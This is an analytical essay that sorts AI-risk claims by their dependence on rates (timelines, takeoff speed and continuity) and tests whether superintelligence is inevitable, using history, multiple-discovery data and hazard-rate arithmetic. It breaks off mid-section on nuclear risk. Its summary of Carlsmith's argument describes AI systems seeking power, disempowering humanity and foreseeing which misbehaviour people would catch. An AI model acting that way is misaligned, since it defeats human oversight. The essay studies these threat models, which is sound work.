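# Eventual inevitability and rates of progress in arguments about AI risk

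## What it means for a claim to depend on rates

Some arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence depend only on the premise that a certain capability will exist one day. Others also depend on how quickly or abruptly it arrives, or on whether researchers finish certain safety work first.

People often claim both that superintelligence with the wrong goals would be dangerous and that we will not learn to align it in time. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. The first, if true, is as true of a machine built in 2400 as of one built next year. The second depends on rates, because it is about whether we will learn to align superintelligence before we build it. A government might make it false by tripling the budget for alignment research.

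Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines it as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A timeline is the time until a specified AI capability exists. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it can vary in both length and abruptness. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online survey of the competing usages, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs as fast if they last minutes to days, moderate if they last months to years, and slow if they last decades to centuries. A long timeline is compatible with a fast takeoff, since human-level AI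 might be sixty years away and superintelligence might follow within a week.

### Four kinds of claim and their tests

The categories of claims below are a working tool, not standard terminology. Each category comes with a thought experiment in which we change the pace of something, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the claim could switch from true to false.

An *eventual claim* stays true however fast or slowly each process runs, as long as someone eventually reaches the capability. We can test whether a claim is eventual by imagining every process slowed equally, and then each process slowed by itself. The danger claim appears to stay true in both cases. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise gives no date, whether or not the book's argument depends on rates.

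Chalmers states one argument both with and without time premises. In the version without them, there will be AI more intelligent than any human; if there is, there will be superintelligence; so there will be superintelligence. The version with them starts a step earlier, with human-level AI arriving "before long", which Chalmers defines as "within centuries". Each later stage follows "soon after", defined as "within decades". If all of history moved ten times more slowly, the version with time premises might well fail, but the other would be unaffected.

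A date alone doesn't mean much, though. The economist Robin Hanson, in *When Is "Soon"?*, replies to Chalmers that "soon" is informative only relative to some other timescale. If a doctor told Hanson that cancer would kill him soon, he would care whether it did so before someone found a cure, or before he had raised his children. He might not mind the cancer running ten times faster than expected if the other processes ran a hundred times faster. So before anyone can sort a claim with a date in it, they need to rewrite it to specify what the event would be early or late for.

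Often the answer is another event. The claim is then an *order claim*, which depends on which of two things happens first. Slowing everything equally leaves the order unchanged, but slowing only one process can reverse it. The in-time claim is an order claim, and *The Order of AI Risks Matters*, a 2023 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes another. It argues that AI could overwhelm existing institutions before it surpasses human ability, and so remove the bodies people would rely on to manage later risks.

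A *speed claim* depends on how fast AI changes compared with something that does not speed up with it, such as law-making or a human lifespan. The test is whether the claim still holds if AI slows while human institutions keep their pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that if every historical process accelerated by the same factor, the same events would happen sooner and history would take the same course. But technology can accelerate without the people who have to deal with it, which amounts to slowing the people down. The paper illustrates this by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Equivalently, the paper suggests, the century could keep its normal length with everyone awake for only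 an hour and forty minutes a day.

Anyone making a claim about speed should also say which AI process is fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting work, separates gains in capability from the spread of AI through the economy. Laboratories could progress faster than governments can track while offices and factories change slowly. Outsiders would then see little of that progress until a company decided to deploy its systems.

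Last, a *shape claim* depends on how large the jump is between one AI system and the next, regardless of how much time passes between them. The test is whether the claim's truth could change if the jump were a different size but every date stayed the same. An example is "the first dangerous system will be so far beyond its predecessor that we will learn nothing about it from safety tests on the predecessor".

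### A worked example

Suppose AI reaches some dangerous capability in year 10 and researchers finish adequate safety methods in year 14, four years late. If both processes ran at half speed, the dates would be years 20 and 28, and the methods would still be late, by eight years. If only capability progress ran at half speed, the dates would be years 20 and 14, and the methods would be six years early.

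More generally, suppose capability takes *a* times as long and safety work takes *b* times as long. The methods come first when 14*b* is less than 10*a*, or when *a*/*b* is greater than 1.4. The order depends only on this ratio, so slowing both by the same factor never changes it.

If the example also includes a legislature, an alarming incident in year 7 gives a clear warning, and a law takes five years from the warning to come into force. At full speed, the law comes into force in year 12, two years after the danger arrives. With AI at half speed, the warning comes in year 14 and the danger in year 20. The law still takes five years, so it comes into force in year 19, one year before the danger.

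| Case | Warning | Law in force | Dangerous capability | Safety methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at full speed | 7 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| AI alone at half speed | 14 | 19 | 20 | 14 |
| AI and safety work at half speed | 14 | 19 | 20 | 28 |
| Everything at half speed, legislature included | 14 | 24 | 20 | 28 |

The bottom row shows the case MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside as unrealistic, in which the legislature slows down too. The law then takes ten years and is late again. Strictly, a speed claim is an order claim in which one side takes a fixed amount of time, but that changes what a slowdown achieves. If AI takes *k* times as long, the gap between warning and danger is 3*k* years. The legislature still needs five years, so the law is in time once *k* exceeds 5/3.

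That gap is what the legislature cares about, and a longer timeline need not widen it. Push the whole AI schedule back ten years without changing its pace and the warning comes in year 17, the danger in year 20 and the law in year 22. It is two years late, exactly as before. (A legislature that acted without waiting for a warning would of course be in a different position.)

The two processes compared in the test for order claims may not be separable. Safety researchers study the systems that capability researchers build, and may come to rely on those systems to do some of the safety work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect that if AI starts to accelerate its own development, it may have to take on more of the safety work too. Suppose the last four years of safety work in the example cannot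 begin until the system due in year 10 exists. Halving the speed of capability progress then moves the danger to year 20 and the methods to year 24, so the danger still comes first. Before relying on a reversal, one has to check that slowing one process does not affect the other.

### Why speed and abruptness differ

The example shows why people should not use "fast takeoff" and "sudden takeoff" as synonyms, as they often do. All the dates can stay the same, with the warning in year 7 and the danger in year 10, while the number of systems built in between varies. In one version, developers build thirty systems in those three years, each slightly more capable than the last. In another, they build nothing between the system that caused the warning and the dangerous one. The legislature is equally late in both versions, but safety researchers are much better off with thirty systems, because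 they can try a method on each, see where it starts to fail, and repair it before the next.

Speed and continuity vary independently. A large jump can take a decade if developers spend that long on a new design that far outperforms the old one. Progress can also be very fast but come in small steps, if a slightly better system appears every week. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats speed as how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and continuity as a measure of surprise, and allows for all four combinations.

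Shah and colleagues build their safety plan on this difference. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability makes no large jumps so long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow relatively gradually. They make no assumption about how fast capability grows per year. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could soar, and capability might then rise abruptly over time but gradually relative to effort. They need continuity so that they can test their methods repeatedly as systems improve, and they can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. They concede that a sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to inputs would count as a jump for their purposes.

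Their measure is not quite the jump between successive systems. A developer who uses a thousand times more computing power for one system than for the last could produce a huge jump while staying on a smooth curve. So the truth of a claim about the curve's shape can depend on how often developers build and test systems, which is at least partly up to them.

Existing vocabulary makes this needlessly hard. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Few economists would call a four-year doubling slow. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, an online essay, argues that a smooth takeoff should on average take less calendar time, since AI would contribute to AI research throughout instead of only near the end. The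 essay offers this as a weak expectation, and it is plausible. Even if it is wrong, "slow takeoff" can mean either many years or small steps, so it is worth asking which someone means when they rest an argument on the term.

### Arguments that mix kinds

Most real arguments contain several premises, and these can be of different kinds. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six, all dated "by 2070":

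1. It will become possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way, with very large effects.
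5. This will grow into the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith says that the main arguments do not require a particular date. He picked 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether the claims come true. Without the date, the premises need different tests. The sixth premise is a judgement about what disempowerment would amount to, and changing the pace of progress does not affect it. The third compares the difficulty of two tasks. It leads to a claim about which happens first once one adds that companies will deploy before anyone has finished the harder task.

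The fifth premise is the one that involves speed. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first, in ways that people notice and correct, and he worries that a short interval between those warnings and far more capable systems would leave little time to react. He thinks it overoptimistic, however, to conclude that the premise fails if AI advances slowly. Recognising a problem does not solve it, more capable systems can foresee which misbehaviour people would catch, and some developers may continue regardless. He points to climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and the problem is still getting worse. He notes the limits of this analogy, but it is enough to show that one has to apply the speed test to the premise rather than assume the result.

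Carlsmith's estimates depend on their date. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Someone who didn't expect the relevant systems until 2150 could accept every undated premise and still reject both figures.

A premise that seems to be only about what eventually happens can also depend on how it happens. Chalmers holds that a superintelligence with the wrong values would bring disaster, partly because humans would have little to offer it and it would have little reason to respect their laws. Hanson objects that such a large gap in power makes sense if one machine suddenly leaps ahead of everyone, but much less sense if civilisation merely speeds up. He argues that generations many steps apart have always differed enormously in power, and that their conflicts stayed manageable because neighbouring generations were roughly matched. If Hanson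 is right, the danger claim depends on a shape premise, namely that one machine leaps ahead suddenly. But his argument requires each generation to bargain successfully with the next, and it offers less reassurance to biological humans who stay as they are while generations of machines go by.

Confusing the kinds of claim can support reassurance as easily as alarm. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments on several sides of the AI risk debate, attributes to ten speakers the argument that progress is narrow and gradual, with no visible path to sudden human-level AI, and that an AI catastrophe is therefore "not imminent or credible". Gradual progress is a decent reason to think a catastrophe is not imminent. To conclude that it is not credible, these speakers also need the premise that the capability will never arrive or that a gradual arrival would make it safe.

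A premise can be true without supporting action now. Suppose everyone agreed that misaligned superintelligence would be catastrophic and that someone would build it in year 200. If adequate safety methods become usable 14 years after work on them starts, researchers who trusted both numbers could wait until year 186 to begin. If the date were year 10 instead, the methods would be four years late even if work started today, unless someone also slowed capability progress or found a faster way to do the safety work.

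## Checking the claim that a technology will arrive whatever we do

An eventual claim needs the premise that someone will reach the capability in the end. Defenders of that premise often say that the technology is "inevitable", which can mean any of three things:

- The technology will come if development continues.
- It will come by a certain date.
- It will come whatever anyone chooses.

If 2060 passes without superintelligence, anyone who predicted it by then was wrong, but it may still be true that superintelligence will arrive if development continues, or that it will arrive whatever we do. If every country bans it and the ban holds forever, the claim that it will arrive whatever we do is false, though it may still be true that continued development would have produced it. Only the claim that the technology will arrive whatever we do implies that trying to stop it is pointless, and most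 of the evidence people offer for that claim instead supports the claim about continued development.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) states a careful version of the claim about continued development, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology here is one that physical laws and material constraints allow.

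The reasoning is that neglect only delays a technology. Funding one field over another can bring some capabilities sooner, but instruments and general understanding keep improving until someone finds an indirect route, or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts accurately enough.

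Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that nobody would reach it even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though science in general continues.

The condition concerns science and technology as a whole, which matters for proposals to ban AI. If governments banned only AI research while neuroscience, mathematics and chip-making continued, the condition would still hold, and the conjecture implies that someone would eventually get round the ban. If such a ban lasted for ever, the conjecture would be false. So nobody can cite the conjecture as proof that such bans must fail, because that is part of what it asserts.

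The conjecture also doesn't specify when a capability arrives, in what order, or what people do with it. Bostrom notes that they may not use it at all. Sandberg likewise reads the conjecture as a claim about what an advanced civilisation could achieve if it needed or wanted to. Applied to AI, the conjecture describes a world in which someone *can* build superintelligence. To conclude that someone *will*, we need a further premise about what people want. Sandberg supplies one by observing that large groups always contain some outliers. This premise is plausible if a small group can do the work cheaply, but weaker if the work takes a major industrial project.

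### The argument that the future is already fixed

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the much bolder claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and the same way, whatever we choose now. They count AI that fully replaces human workers among these technologies. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement.

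Barnett and colleagues start from a "tech tree", in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, they say, invention follows quickly, and often several people make the same invention at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

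They add that isolated societies develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, bureaucracies and professional armies. Finally, they argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but nothing substitutes for nuclear weapons, and many countries built them.

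The tech tree is the least controversial part of the argument, but it also establishes the least. It implies that electric lighting could not have come before electricity generation, but not that anyone had to invent electric lighting. Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They therefore have no argument that AI will arrive by any particular date, and the date matters a good deal if safety work needs the extra time.

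### What simultaneous invention shows

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. They asked if it was not inevitable, given railways and electric motors. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable if the preconditions are in place, and do not depend on any single inventor.

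Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are what need explaining. But in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton sets two conditions for calling a discovery "virtually inevitable". The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and an appreciable number of investigators must have turned their attention to the problem. Social needs or developments within the science can draw their attention. Governments and funders influence both, so whether the second condition is met depends partly on their choices.

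Multiple discovery is good evidence that individuals are replaceable. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's case of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after he died, until other scientists made them again. If one AI researcher or company gives up, we should expect others to find the same methods. But these cases don't show what happens when everyone gives up, because in all of them people were free to keep looking, and a list of inventions leaves out any that nobody ever made.

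Lists of striking examples don't show how often independent discovery happens either, but Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If they were on average halfway through those projects, the risk per project was about 2.5%. A study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 found that 2.9% involved independent discovery by more than one team. For US patents, Clancy's generous estimate is 0.02%.

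If a scientist abandons an idea, and each year there is a 2% chance that someone else publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.98^20, or 67%. Clancy thinks important ideas attract many more people, and with a yearly chance of 10%, that chance falls to 12%. He concludes that the main trunk of our technical knowledge is robust, though its branches and twigs are not. Superintelligence would surely belong to the trunk, since so many people already see its importance.

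The same arithmetic shows the difference between "eventually" and "by a certain date". At 2% a year, probably no one will have found the idea after 20 years, but there is a 98% chance that someone will have found it after 200. This assumes the rate stays at 2% for two centuries, and Clancy warns that it could rise as related knowledge grows, or fall as scientists move on to other things. A lasting worldwide ban would be an attempt to push the rate close to zero.

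In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested Merton's view with data on over 40 million journal articles. They looked for papers that displaced the main earlier work they built on, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and not the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, each reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Among 12,564 influential papers of this kind, they found that a few predecessors had far more successors than Merton's statistical model predicts. This fits Clancy's point about important ideas.

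They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, while funding and infrastructure shape how and when they happen. Their method can't support so strong a conclusion, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without being the same discovery, and the data contain only breakthroughs that someone made. Even if the conclusion were true, it wouldn't show that the date is fixed, since funding and infrastructure would still affect the timing.

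Isolated societies are a better test, because each one has to discover things for itself. Clancy describes two modern cases that are cleaner than the Aztecs. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew further apart every year. In the Cold War, American mathematicians went without some Soviet results for decades. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. So separate research communities can diverge a great deal over a few decades.

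They might still converge over centuries. In another article, Clancy suggests this could happen because useful technologies may be a small part of everything possible, and many routes may lead to the same regularities in nature. If so, the technologies we eventually develop are fairly fixed, even though their timing and order are not.

### Steering, accidents and competition

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago attacks the Mechanize essay on this question of timing and order. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built long paved roads and handcarts need no draught animals. In the second century BC, the Greeks built a geared machine for astronomical calculation, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. These cases are evidence against the view that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites.

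Drago anticipates the reply that Mexico City is full of wheels today. He answers that this reply makes the theory unfalsifiable, and that Mexico adopted wheeled vehicles from elsewhere rather than inventing them. He is right that we can learn nothing from such a case about what the Aztecs would have done on their own. But the completion conjecture requires only one society to succeed, and one developer would likewise be enough to build superintelligence.

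Drago's main positive example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power when these could not compete with fossil fuels, and now they can. Drago takes this as proof that people can steer technology, and it is a good example of influencing the order in which technologies develop. It is less relevant to whether people can forgo a capability altogether, since governments added a substitute.

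He also notices that Barnett and colleagues narrow their thesis. They first claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, but later that only those with decisive advantages are unstoppable. Drago objects that this lets them dismiss any abandoned technology as one that was never decisive. Judging the size of a technology's advantage before checking whether anyone built it avoids this problem. Nuclear weapons are a fair test, since Barnett and colleagues chose the example. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, counts between 31 and 38 countries that had programmes to build nuclear weapons or consider building them, and reports that most of these programmes were abandoned. Many states can therefore turn down a large military advantage, though not all of them did.

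Other critics appeal to accidents. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this to be a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had, and a nuclear war had followed, industrial civilisation might have collapsed and advanced AI might never have come. This possibility is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the future is fixed, but it doesn't undermine Bostrom's claim, because a collapse on that scale would make his condition false.

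In *On Technological Determinism*, his 2015 typology of the claims people make under that name, the political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He argues that people's choices do a lot to shape a technology in any particular case, but that over long periods military and economic competition constrains which choices survive.

If competition drives a technology's arrival, ending the competition might prevent it. In a shorter chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom notes that when one country stopped its own growth in the past, others kept growing and could eventually invade it or force it to reform. A world with a single decision-maker would have no such outside competitor. So anyone who says that superintelligence will come whatever we choose is also predicting that neither a world government nor a lasting agreement among the main powers will ever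 stop it. The history of aluminium smelting provides little evidence for this political prediction.

### Technologies that people held back

The history of restraint bears more directly on this claim. Maas's essay lists dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas said in an online comment that his working list had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed much more analysis. Here are some cases from Maas, Sandberg, and Barnett and colleagues.

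| Technology | What held it back | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle for weaving | Apparently nobody thought of it | Arrived in 1733, after 5,000 years of weaving |
| Mechanised sawmills in England | A mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them | Arrived after centuries |
| Neural networks | Early attention and funding went to other kinds of AI | Arrived, perhaps decades late |
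| Margarine in Canada | A ban from 1886 to 1949 | Legal once the ban ended |
| Strong encryption | US export controls in the 1990s | Spread worldwide; the controls collapsed within five years |
| Military weather control | A 1977 treaty, and methods that worked badly | Still not militarily useful |
| Human reproductive cloning | Bans in most countries, and very little demand | Nobody has developed it |

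The first five eventually arrived. They show that dates can shift by decades or centuries, sometimes for silly reasons, but they aren't evidence that anyone can prevent a technology permanently. Weather control and cloning are more promising counterexamples, though each has an explanation other than restraint. The methods for controlling the weather were poor, and hardly anyone wanted to clone people. Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take many decades to give a country any competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

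Maas argues that we underestimate how common restraint is. The weapons that states built are well known, while the ones they rejected get little attention, and we tend to assume that those would never have worked. This is a fair point, but we can also make the opposite mistake and treat a technical failure as a choice. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

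Blinding laser weapons make a cleaner test, because the technology was nearly ready. According to Sandberg, the United Nations issued a protocol against them on 13 October 1995, and it came into force on 30 July 1998. It forbids its parties to use weapons designed to blind people. The Red Cross said at the time that production and proliferation had "appeared imminent", and that this was the first ban on a weapon of military interest before its first battlefield use since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868. Sandberg reports broad support for the protocol and little interest in the weapons since. He adds that militaries have developed other lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly circumvent the protocol.

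The protocol on blinding lasers neither prevented nor postponed the capability to make them. A country that can build a laser to dazzle soldiers could presumably build one to blind them, so this case doesn't count against Bostrom's conjecture. The protocol restrained the *use* of these weapons, and so far the restraint has held for 28 years. We can't yet tell whether it has prevented their use permanently or only postponed it, and it helps that armies have plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. Still, people foresaw a feasible weapon and decided not to use it, and anyone who claims that useful technologies always get used has to explain why.

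Superintelligence would be a harder case. If one army broke the protocol, its victims would suffer, but the rest of the world would carry on and other countries could punish the offender. If misaligned superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, a single violation could be fatal. Sandberg finds that none of the bans he examined was completely effective. He thinks bans work better when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide on a ban and enforce it, and that they fail when the technology is cheap to develop in hidden places, when incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

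The picture for AI is mixed by these standards. Training the most capable systems takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but many companies and governments want the results, and software is easy to copy. Maas adds that some past projects were easier to abandon because they offered no profitable products along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each new system. He still recommends studying restraint as a backup strategy.

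In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law.

### Easy and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares think we can know that a technology is coming without knowing when. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls". Their example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

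Other examples of bad timing are easy to find. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The brothers flew two years later. Fusion power has been "twenty years away" for fifty years. MIRI concludes that experts have been much better at judging whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when the breakthrough will come.

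A technology can be feasible without being certain to arrive. Szilard could easily tell from the physics that a bomb was possible. But building one by 1945 also depended on the American government's decision to pay for an enormous wartime project, a decision he was trying to influence. His judgment about the physics would not, on its own, have justified saying that a bomb would arrive whatever anyone did.

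Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the distinction to what happens *after* someone builds superintelligence. In another supplement, *One Extinction Scenario*, they say an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, because many paths lead to the same outcome. Bostrom makes a similar point about a traveller, saying we may have no idea where she will be one hour into her journey but know where she will be after five. Likewise, nobody can predict the minute in which a single radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion.

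Critics rightly object that an endpoint isn't always easier to predict than the path to it. Weather forecasts, for example, are more accurate three days ahead than ten. We can predict where the traveller will end up because we know her destination, and that the atom will eventually decay because we know its decay rate. So anyone who claims an endpoint is easy to predict has to explain why different paths would lead to it. The claims that someone will build superintelligence and that it will kill everyone need separate explanations. Heavy investment, strong competition and the existence of human brains support the first claim but not the second. Brains are relevant because they show that at least human-level intelligence is physically possible.

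If we know how a process will end, we usually know something about the steps before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should appear in the sky next month. We can therefore reasonably ask people with a theory about superintelligence what they expect to see on the way to it, but we shouldn't demand every detail or assume that clear signs will come early enough to be useful.

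### When an undated prediction should lose support

Critics can ask for such signs partly because waiting cannot refute a prediction that has no date. If superintelligence does not arrive one year, it could still arrive the next. In *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the writer Scott Alexander imagines people who worry about each new size of AI system, only for each to turn out safe. Critics might conclude that the worriers are oversensitive and stop listening. Alexander replies that repeated false alarms about when a danger will arrive are weak evidence about whether it will. People who kept expecting Fidel Castro to die sooner than he did were still right that he would eventually die.

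In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, a reader asked when someone who wrongly believes that a thing is inevitable ought to give up. Another answered with an example. Suppose you are 99% sure that an event will happen, and you think it equally likely on each of the next 1,000 days. After *n* days without it, your confidence should be

0.99 × (1 − *n*/1000) ÷ [0.99 × (1 − *n*/1000) + 0.01]

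One day without the event barely changes how confident you should be that it will ever happen. After 900 such days your confidence should be about 91%, and after 990 about 50%. Over those 990 days, the chance that the event happens the next day rises from about 0.1% to about 5%, so you can reasonably become less sure that it will ever happen and more worried that it will happen tomorrow.

The result depends heavily on how widely you spread your expectations. If you had spread the same 99% over 10,000 days, you would still be almost 99% sure after 990 of them. If you refuse to spread it over any period, no amount of waiting will count against your claim. Someone who says only "it will come eventually" has this problem, because they have not said what would change their mind. They might still have excellent reasons for the claim, but its record so far can't be one of them.

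Castro's case was easier because we know how long people live. Reaching 110 would not have suggested that he was immortal, but reaching 150 would have given people some reason to doubt that he would die. We have no comparable data for AI, and it isn't obvious what to measure. If someone thinks that danger depends on how much computing power developers use, a thousandfold increase in one year without incident is evidence against their view, but ten years in which nobody trains a larger system are not. So before accepting that superintelligence is inevitable, we should ask how many years without it, or how large an increase in computing power, would make the person claiming this half as sure.

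## Calculating whether a repeated risk makes disaster certain

A disaster can also seem inevitable if a civilisation with dangerous technology faces a small chance of it every year, indefinitely, just as anyone who keeps rolling two dice will eventually get a double six. But a civilisation's odds can change over time, unlike those of dice, so whether disaster is certain depends on how they change.

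The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. To find the chance of surviving to time *t*, add up the hazard over the whole period and take the exponential of minus the total:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−*H*(*t*)), where *H*(*t*) is the hazard accumulated from now until time *t*

The accumulated hazard can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. At a constant 0.1% a year, it reaches 1 after 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long is *e*⁻¹, or about 37%. The chance of surviving is 50% at about 693 years and about one in 22,000 at 10,000 years.

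Any constant risk above zero makes disaster certain eventually, but it can take a very long time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. Even at that upper limit, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving another 600,000 years or so. It therefore helps to ask anyone who says that disaster is certain how long they expect it to take.

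### When the total stays finite

Eventual disaster is certain only if the accumulated hazard grows without limit. A hazard can stay above zero forever and still have a finite total, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. People often leave this condition out when they argue that disaster will happen sooner or later because there will always be some risk.

Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls by 2% of its current value each year. The hazard summed over all time is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, so the chance of surviving forever is *e*^(−0.5), or about 61%. If the hazard stayed at 1%, the chance of surviving 500 years would be less than 1%.

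Disaster can be certain even if the hazard falls over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a hazard that falls only in proportion to 1/*t* still has an infinite total. The table compares four hazards that all start at 1% a year.

| Hazard in year *t* | Hazard in year 100 | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1/(100 + *t*) | 0.5% | 9% | 0 |
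| 100/(100 + *t*)² | 0.25% | 40% | 37% |
| Falls by 2% a year | 0.14% | 61% | 61% |

Someone living in year 100 of the second or third world would see a hazard well below its starting level and might struggle to tell which world they were in, even though disaster is certain in only one of them.

Even the claim that disaster is certain in the end therefore depends on a premise about rates. In the last row of the table, the total is the starting hazard divided by the speed at which it falls. If safety improves half as fast, the total doubles to 1 and the chance of surviving forever drops from 61% to 37%. If safety stops improving, disaster becomes certain. Slowing everything equally leaves the total unchanged, because a hazard of 0.5% that falls by 1% a year also adds up to 0.5.

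We also have to allow for not knowing the hazard. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% a year for ever or zero. The chance of surviving for ever is then 50%, because there is a 50% chance that we were never in danger. Putting the average hazard of 0.5% a year into the formula would give the wrong answer that disaster is certain. Surviving is also evidence that the hazard is zero, so after 100 years without a disaster the chance of that rises to 73%, even though the hazard itself has not changed.

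### What 71 years without nuclear war show

In 1960 the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, argued that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". He called this a statistical truth and then put a date on it. Without an agreement to restrict nuclear arms, starting with a halt to tests, he expected the arms race to accelerate and China and several other states to have bombs within six years. In that case, he called it a "certainty" that some bombs would go off within ten years at most.

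No nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in war during the 1960s. This does not strictly refute Snow, because his forecast was conditional and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop all tests except underground ones. But the arms race continued, China tested a bomb in 1964, and it is hard to believe that moving tests underground was all that prevented an otherwise certain explosion.

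A 95% chance of an explosion within ten years requires a hazard of about 30% a year. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman counts the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, which gives 71 years without a nuclear war. We can use this period to compare the 30% hazard with lower rates. The last column uses Hellman's figure of 85 years for the life expectancy of a child born today.

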